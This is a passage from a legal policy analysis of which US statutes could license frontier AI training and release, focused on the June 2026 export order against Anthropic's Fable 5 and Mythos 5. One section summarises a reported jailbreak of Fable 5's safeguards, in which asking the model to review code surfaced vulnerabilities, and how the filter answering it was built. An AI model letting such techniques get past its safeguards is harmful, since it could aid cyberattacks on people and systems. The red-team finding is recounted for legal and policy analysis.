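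Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make. The first was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. He thought either side could win that dispute, though the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits. That looked much more like a demand for a new product, and Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein cited James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who wrote that if Congress meant to force companies to make unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

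Baker's point counts even more heavily against the sample rule. An order to retrain Claude would at least produce something the military wanted, while an order not to train a model produces nothing, and Title I doesn't mention such an order. But the government may not need to win in court because, as Baker also observed, merely having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get what they want by negotiation.

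### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies "to help provide for the national defense", and it gives companies that act under such an agreement a defense against antitrust suits. That defense could be useful to AI developers because competitors that agree to delay their products, or to limit how fast they build bigger ones, risk violating antitrust law. LawAI suggests that developers could use section 708 to adopt common safety standards, share information about dangerous capabilities, or agree on a pace for the growth of training runs.

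The President must first find that existing conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense" or to its preparedness programs. Trump made a finding in those words on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to Hegseth on munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He could make a similar finding about AI at any time.

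An agreement of this kind could cover both halves of the sample rule. Its members might promise not to train above 10^26 operations until an outside body had reviewed their plans, and not to release a model that failed a test. But a developer that refused to join would not be bound by it. Official pressure can make refusing harder. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October as a licensing system in practice. However, this pressure does not create a legal duty to comply.

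### Did the act lapse?

Most provisions of the Defense Production Act expired on September 30, 2025, which left the government's power to issue priority ratings uncertain, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress revived them in November, but only until January 30, 2026. In December 2025 it extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

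The U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have updated the act and extended it for longer than Congress eventually did. Congress instead used a stopgap spending law to extend the act again, to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

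If Congress lets that date pass, section 705 and Title I will lapse again, but section 708 will remain in force because Congress exempted it from the expiry clause. The government could then still approve agreements among AI developers but could no longer use the act to require information from them. Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, so another extension is likely. But an agency that based a permanent reporting system on section 705 would have to plan for gaps like the one in autumn 2025.

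### The Federal Trade Commission and unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, and the FTC can use it without an emergency or a link to defense. The sample rule would cover honest developers as well as those that lie about their safety tests, so the FTC would have to show that unlicensed training or untested release is unfair. To do that, it must meet all three parts of the test in section 5(n).

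1. **Substantial injury.** The practice must cause substantial injury to consumers, or be likely to. Training alone injures no consumer, since nobody outside the company can use the model yet. The FTC would have to argue from what might happen after a release or a theft. Release is a better target, because the FTC can act on likely harm and can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive people.
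2. **No reasonable way to avoid it.** Consumers must be unable to protect themselves. The FTC could probably show this for the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model they had never used. It would have more trouble with a customer who chose a product despite clear warnings.
3. **No greater benefit.** The injury must outweigh the benefits to consumers and competition. A compute threshold is a poor fit here, because it covers every model above a certain size, including those whose benefits are large and whose dangers are small.

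LawAI sees a precedent in data security. Congress never passed a general law on how companies must protect customers' data, so the FTC treated careless protection as an unfair practice and sued one company at a time. Most of the cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. In several cases, companies had to delete models they had built from illegally collected data. A federal appeals court accepted the FTC's basic theory in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), however, another appeals court threw out an FTC order to maintain a "reasonable" security programme because the order did not tell the company what to do. An order to test models "adequately" before release could fail for the same reason.

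The FTC would need a rule to bind the whole industry, and Congress has made FTC rules on unfair practices unusually slow to issue. Under section 18 of the FTC Act, the agency must publish an advance notice and send it to committees of Congress before proposing a rule. It must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". It must also offer an informal hearing, where opponents may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and the final rule must define the forbidden practice "with specificity". The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took from December 2021 to February 2024, even with little opposition.

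The FTC must show that a practice is prevalent, which may be difficult for the sample rule. It can rely on earlier orders against the same practice or on other evidence of a widespread pattern. But the FTC has never ruled that training a model with more than 10^26 operations without permission is unfair, and very few companies train models with that much computation.

The FTC tried a quicker route in April 2024, when it banned nearly all noncompete clauses, the contract terms that stop workers from joining a rival. It called them an unfair method of competition, a separate category in section 5 that is exempt from the slow procedure, and relied on a short clause in section 6(g) that lets it make rules to carry out the act. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside nationwide in August 2024, in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*. The judge held that section 6(g) does not let the FTC make substantive rules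 about competition, and that the FTC had not justified such a broad ban. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had accepted the FTC's reading of section 6(g) a month earlier, so the courts have not settled the point. But the FTC dropped its appeal of the Texas ruling in September 2025.

If the FTC tried to license AI training as a matter of fair competition, it would therefore have a recent defeat to overcome. Its theory would also be odd, because developers compete by building better models. Opponents would argue that a rule this important can't rest on a word as vague as "unfair." NetChoice, a technology trade group, made that argument in its explainer *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate “Major Questions Doctrine”* against a bill that would have let the FTC write privacy rules under the same language.

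That leaves the FTC with individual cases, and in 2026 it began investigating frontier developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

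The FTC can already investigate unfair and deceptive practices without a new rule. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it require companies to supply information for an industry study, even if it suspects no wrongdoing. Section 6(b) could therefore substitute for section 705 of the Defense Production Act and, unlike section 705, does not expire this month.

Subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law, but they can lead to limits on release. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. If the investigation ended in a settlement that required specific tests before each launch, the companies that signed would be subject to half of the sample rule. Other developers would not be, at least at first, though the FTC could later cite such settlement orders as evidence that a practice was prevalent.

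LawAI doubted that the FTC wanted this role, and noted that commentators had called section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. The 2026 investigation shows that the FTC is more interested in safety questions than LawAI expected, but it does not make the unfairness test better suited to a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. By LawAI's count, presidents have used it as the only or main statute in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, he can investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a wide range of dealings. The Supreme Court's tariff decision,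 *Learning Resources v. Trump*, showed that judges will not read every power the President wants into that list, but "prevent" and "prohibit" plainly cover a ban.

The difficulty is that the main clause covers only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". An American company that trains a model in an American data centre, for American customers, may hold no such property. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors, foreign customers or a model that a foreign company has paid to use early. However, a foreign shareholder ordinarily owns shares in the company, not its computers or models. If a judge treated owning shares as an interest in the company's property, the President would gain control of almost every large business in the country.

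IEEPA works better where a foreign party is directly involved. LawAI suggests that the government could require foreign companies to meet safety standards before they sell AI services in the United States, or require American developers to test a model before they sell access to it abroad. Executive Order 14110 relied on the act for a narrower measure. Under that order, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that could let one of them train a powerful model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal rested on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. It drew much less criticism than the DPA reports, probably because it dealt with foreign customers, whose transactions IEEPA ordinarily covers.

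Even then, section 1702(b)(3), known as the Berman Amendment, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", with exceptions for some items that export-control law already covers. Its examples include publications, films, photographs and artworks, and it applies to any format. Courts enforced it in 2020 against the Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban, partly because the app carries films, photographs and other informational materials across borders.

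How the exclusion applies to AI is unsettled. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are text and images, which Congress protected. But the Treasury Department's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Published weights already exist, but they are long lists of numbers that instruct a computer, and no person can read them for information. The limit to existing materials is also only Treasury's reading of the statute, and since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to decide whether it is the best reading.

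The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares IEEPA with export-control law as a basis for cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's models. It finds IEEPA broader in some ways, since American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but a weaker basis overall, mainly because of the Berman Amendment. IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the sample rule, which applies to everyone in the country whether or not a foreigner is involved.

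### The Communications Act and other long shots

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 would give the President the most drastic power of these statutes if a court accepted its use against AI. In a war or a national emergency, the President may close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Computers emit such radiation, so one could argue that the section lets him shut down a data centre in the middle of a training run. But it covers only devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress was worried about signals that could guide enemy aircraft, and a data centre is not a navigational aid. LawAI calls the use of this section against AI systems unprecedented and does not expect it.

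Government contracts are a more practical tool. The Procurement Act lets the President set policies for federal purchasing, and courts generally require only a "reasonably close nexus" between a policy and an economical, efficient purchasing system. LawAI thinks a safety clause in every federal AI contract would probably survive a court challenge. That may be too confident, since several appeals courts blocked President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. A clause about the product the government is buying is more closely tied to purchasing than a rule about workers' health, but a clause about the developer's other models would look more like the vaccine rule. A developer could also avoid the clause by giving up federal business. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth used contract terms to loosen limits, directing that Defense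 Department AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Weapons statutes cover only particular dangers. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, so the Energy Department could argue that a model able to produce such data needs a permit. The statutes on biological and chemical weapons forbid anyone to "knowingly" help make them, and the government could ask a court to stop a release on that ground. It would have to show that the developer knew it was helping to make such a weapon, which is hard when the model also has legitimate uses, such as helping students with chemistry. None of these statutes mentions compute, and none would support a rule that covers a model simply because it is large.

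### How the candidates compare

| Statute | Reach over training | Reach over release | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Can require reports on planned training runs | Can require the results of tests already run | Gives no power to forbid anything, and expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| DPA, Title I | Might steer chips away from a developer | Very little, since a finished model is not scarce | Congress wrote it to obtain goods for defense, and it has the same expiry date |
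| DPA, section 708 | Whatever limits developers agree to | Whatever limits developers agree to | Any developer can refuse to join |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Almost none, since training alone injures no consumer | Orders against individual companies, and perhaps a rule after years of procedure | The FTC must prove likely injury that outweighs a model's benefits |
| IEEPA | Foreign customers who rent American computing power | Sales and transfers that involve a foreign party | Needs a foreign interest and excludes informational materials |
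| Communications Act, section 606(c) | In theory, closing a data centre in an emergency | In theory, closing the computers that run a model | Covers devices that can serve as navigational aids |
| Procurement Act | Conditions on companies that sell to the government | The same | A developer can give up federal contracts |
| Atomic Energy Act | A permit for models able to produce nuclear weapons data | The same | Covers one danger and raises free-speech objections |

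## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the only statute the government has used to take a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to bar Anthropic from providing its two newest models to any foreign person without a licence, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours. The act controls exports, but most affected users only sent questions to a model that stayed on servers they did not control. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic was exporting anything to them, and Congress has made it unusually hard to get a court to decide.

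### Items, licences and deemed exports

ECRA covers things with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The statute and the regulations both apply to an "item", which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018) defines as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", such as a machine's blueprints.

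The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over nearly every item in the United States and every American-made item abroad. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, however, an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. An exporter usually needs one only if BIS lists the item on its Commerce Control List and restricts the destination, or if BIS restricts the buyer or the intended use.

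A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons, so the engineer could show them the same designs without a licence.

BIS can also require a licence for a particular export by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, even if the item is not on the list. Section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA authorizes this form of notice. The letter takes effect immediately, without notice and comment, and BIS does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers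 in China, often before it issued a public rule. Anyone who willfully disobeys such a letter faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Before 2026, BIS had tried once to control AI models themselves through a general rule. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to the control list. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in the sample rule. BIS also claimed control over weights that a company produced abroad on controlled American chips. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". BIS stopped enforcing it, but the passage on model weights was still in the regulations in April 2026.

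### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic intended Fable 5 for the general public and gave it strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their report reached the government. According to an administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

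At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, and that it covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not release the models to its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

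He cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR, in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick's order restricted access only for foreign persons. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

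Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, after two weeks of daily talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had evaluated "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for some users. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted.

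Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, a change that Lutnick confirmed on X, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce had acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its post that day, Anthropic promised to

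- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether, so these promises are not licence conditions. Breaking one would not in itself violate export law, but BIS could send another letter.

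### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally block. They disagree about how dangerous that was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The official who spoke to Axios said the model also had to stay locked down because the government needed a few weeks to harden its own national security systems, which would have taken time whether or not Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

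Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more harmless programming requests to be refused.

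Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything officials offered in public, and outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. But the company also had a lot of money at stake and chose which results to publish. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a dangerous model can have strong safeguards, but together they make the case for an emergency shutdown harder to follow.

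### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. The EAR cover intangible technology as well as goods, and BIS had used is-informed letters before. But the strength of the government's case depends on whether it thinks Anthropic was exporting the model's weights, its answers, or access to the model.

The weights fit most easily into export law. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so sending them abroad would be much like sending blueprints. Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to them would probably be a deemed export. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would not have affected those customers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some of the people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

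Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, not just their weights, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a first. The law firm points out that he also did not identify the items that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, although the definition of technology requires this. This gap may not be serious, because a model together with the program that runs it is at least arguably software, which is an item in its own right.

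Some of a model's answers can also be controlled technology. A chatbot's instructions for building a restricted radar component are as useful to a user in Iran as the same instructions emailed by an engineer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers and that the company running the model is the exporter, even if the user tricked the model into responding. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that the State Department's separate arms-export rules would probably restrict.

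This theory could justify a ban on particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify this way, because most people ask about things like recipes, spreadsheets and homework. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The jailbreak dispute would then matter legally as well as politically. But Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or tie the models to particular restricted items.

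Most of the order's practical effect depended on the remaining theory, access, which is also the weakest. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable begins with the rule that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns about it in an oral or written exchange. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the code or the design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

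The EAR also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. An American company can therefore let a foreign employee in Boston run a program even if it could not show that employee the source code that programmers wrote. Using Fable 5 reveals even less, because the user never has a copy of the model.

The object-code exclusion does not help users outside the country, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But Anthropic seems not to have transmitted the model out of the United States when it served a user in Toronto, because only the answer crossed the border. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

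Commerce can reply that access to a frontier model gives away more than access to an ordinary program. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, and BIS still does not treat object code as a release. This answer is good but incomplete, because distillation at scale may be cheaper than rebuilding a complicated program. The larger problem for Commerce is that distillation takes so many queries. The risk of it could justify limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

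The government could also rely on section 734.19 of the EAR, which BIS added in December 2024. Under that section, a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorization as the software. Commerce could compare a customer's login to such a key. But a software key normally unlocks a program that the customer already has or is about to receive, and Anthropic's customers never receive the model.

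Rozenshtein, like the Harvard essay, thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, so their positions are closer than they first appear. The export-control framework plausibly covers model weights and some outputs, but a ban on all foreign access depends on a reading that BIS's own guidance had pointed against for years. After *Loper Bright*, a judge free to choose the best reading would probably reject that one.

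### The two provisions in the letter

Even if access is an export, the order has to fit the provisions that Lutnick cited. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote section 744.22 to restrict exports to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching those services. Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies.

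Commerce could defend the worldwide licence requirement by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account under a Canadian name, so blocking China alone would not work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce's argument would also support worldwide controls on almost any powerful product that people can use online. Anthropic had little prospect of obtaining licences, since BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

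Section 4817(b)(1) poses a different difficulty because its interim controls apply to technology that the government has "identified" under section 4817(a). The government must identify it through an interagency process that includes a notice and comment period. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

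Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. His answer is sufficient under section 744.22, which does not mention any such review, but not under section 4817, which allows interim controls only for technology that an interagency process has already identified.

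The government might argue that it identified AI long before June, because BIS listed AI in a November 2018 request for public comments on possible emerging technologies. But BIS was asking for help in deciding what to control, so the request is weak support for controls on two products that Anthropic released more than seven years later. The government would be safer relying on the general power in section 4813(a)(15), which requires neither a finding about military intelligence nor an earlier identification. The House members asked whether Commerce was also relying on that section.

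### What the Remote Access Security Act suggests

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS much of the power it later claimed to have. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA controls, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. At the time of the vote, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

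The bill mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". BIS could use the new power where remote use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, the advocacy group FDD Action urged Congress in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) to pass the bill and close what it called a dangerous loophole.

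A developer would use all this to argue that existing law does not cover access. It is useful but not decisive, because the question is what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and a vote by one chamber eight years later is weak evidence of that. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The vote carries more weight together with BIS's three advisory opinions, because the agency and the House understood the law the same way before the dispute with Anthropic began.

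If the bill became law, it would fix the weakest part of the June order. BIS would still have to make the required finding of risk and control the model itself in a lawful way.

### Why the APA offers little help

A court would normally hear many of the objections so far under the APA, but ECRA largely rules that out. Section 4821(a), under the U.S. Code heading *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions under the export-control part of the act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5.

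The exemption removes nearly every APA protection a developer would want to use. Without section 553, BIS can write rules without notice and comment. Without sections 701 to 706, a company cannot bring an ordinary APA lawsuit, ask for a stay under section 705 or argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. Under the APA, Anthropic could have made serious arguments that Lutnick gave no reasons and did not restrict similar models, but the exemption leaves it no obvious way to raise them in court.

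Congress made an exception for civil penalties, which BIS can impose under ECRA only after offering a formal hearing on the record. A developer could in theory ignore an is-informed letter and argue at that hearing, or in a criminal trial, that it never exported anything. In a criminal case, a judge would have to decide what "export" means before a jury could convict. Few executives would want to risk prison to settle that question. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction for each violation, which could be a very large sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

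### Constitutional claims and ultra vires review

Congress exempted these functions from the APA but did not expressly bar all court challenges to them. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that a statute bars constitutional claims only if it says so very clearly, and section 4821 does not mention the Constitution.

A company in Anthropic's position would have a reasonable due process argument under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that before ordering a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms for national security reasons, the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic likewise got a letter without an explanation. The government would answer that it had to act at once and that the company could make its case afterwards, as Anthropic did. Even if a court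 agreed with Anthropic, it might order only better procedure, which would leave BIS free to impose the same restriction again.

A free-speech claim is harder to predict. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not hold the controls unconstitutional. No settled rule covers model weights or access to a chatbot. A developer could also claim that officials were punishing it for its views. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic before the June order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but a court would still need evidence that this hostility led to Commerce's decision.

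Besides bringing constitutional claims, a developer can ask for ultra vires review, which judges developed for agency action plainly beyond the agency's power. The standard example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had forbidden the National Labor Relations Board to put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without a vote, and the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit even though the statute provided no way to bring one.

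Ultra vires review rarely succeeds, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowner tried to stop a private company from storing nuclear waste in West Texas. The Court held 6–3 that they could not use the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the commission's licensing proceeding. It also rejected ultra vires review. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an agency must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, and that a merely arguable legal error is not enough. He compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass. Ultra vires review is also unavailable if a statute provides another adequate route to court or rules out every other form of review.

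Under this test, the strongest argument against the June order may fail. A judge could think that using a chatbot is not an export and still rule for BIS, because ECRA does not specifically forbid controls on remote access. The act's definition of export also begins with "includes", which leaves some room for things it does not list. It is uncertain whether *Loper Bright* applies outside the APA, but that matters less here, because *Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best reading of a statute, and an agency can win in ultra vires review with a worse one.

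A challenger would do better to target the missing identification process under section 4817, which Congress made mandatory. BIS could respond by relying on section 4813(a)(15) instead. IEEPA's protection for "informational materials" comes closest to a specific prohibition. Section 4813(b) of ECRA provides that its authority "may not be used" to control items that IEEPA protects, and section 4817(b)(4) repeats the limit for emerging technologies. This text points against the Harvard Law Review essay's description of the protection as a limit that the EAR lack.

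A developer would still have to show that a model or its answers are informational materials, and no court has decided whether they are. The exceptions to the protection also refer to an older export statute that Congress mostly repealed in 2018, so it is unclear how far they still apply. A judge who found these questions difficult would probably conclude that BIS had not violated a specific prohibition.

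Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, but Commerce withdrew the order before any court had to decide these issues. A further issue is whether the major questions doctrine applies to such a broad use of export law.

### What export law could do to the sample rule

ECRA does not give BIS power over training as such. The statute covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). It also covers some activities of Americans anywhere, but only those connected with matters such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. An American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the weights there does none of these things, so BIS could not require it to get a licence merely because the run exceeds 10^26 operations.

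BIS could still make training difficult through deemed exports. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, who may need to work with the weights and the training code. If BIS required a licence for each of them, it could deny the licences or, under section 4813(a)(5), attach conditions to them. The developer could avoid the requirement by giving that work only to citizens, permanent residents and other protected people, but it would lose valuable staff and probably much time. The June order covered foreign employees, so Anthropic faced a version of this problem until Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

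The release half of the sample rule is much closer to what BIS can do. BIS could put the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list, as it did in January 2025, and refuse to license their export until the developer passed a safety test. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use the list's temporary category for newly controlled items, as it did in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. BIS could do either without notice and comment, though ECRA requires advance notice to two congressional committees of proposed changes to the EAR. A published rule would treat developers more equally than private letters, and developers would know the threshold before they started training.

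A control on weights would not apply to customers who only use a model online. To restrict their access, BIS would need either the contested reading of "release" or a new law such as the Remote Access Security Act. Even then, it could restrict only foreign users. The June order affected Americans because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If developers become able to check nationality reliably, they will be able to keep serving Americans during a foreign ban, and the government will no longer be able to use export controls to stop a domestic release.

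The power to delay a launch may influence developers even without a formal rule. Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that stay outside the President's voluntary framework, according to S&P Global. A developer that expects an is-informed letter has good reason to let the government test its model first.

Export law is least useful when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. An agency would most want to stop this kind of release in advance, because nobody can recall the copies. Yet the EAR exclude software and information that a developer makes available to the public without limits on further distribution, and the AI Diffusion Rule also exempted open models. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided these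 controls. BIS could try to narrow the exclusion, as it has long done for encryption software, but developers would then argue that published weights are informational materials that Congress has put beyond BIS's reach.

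## The major questions doctrine applied to AI restrictions

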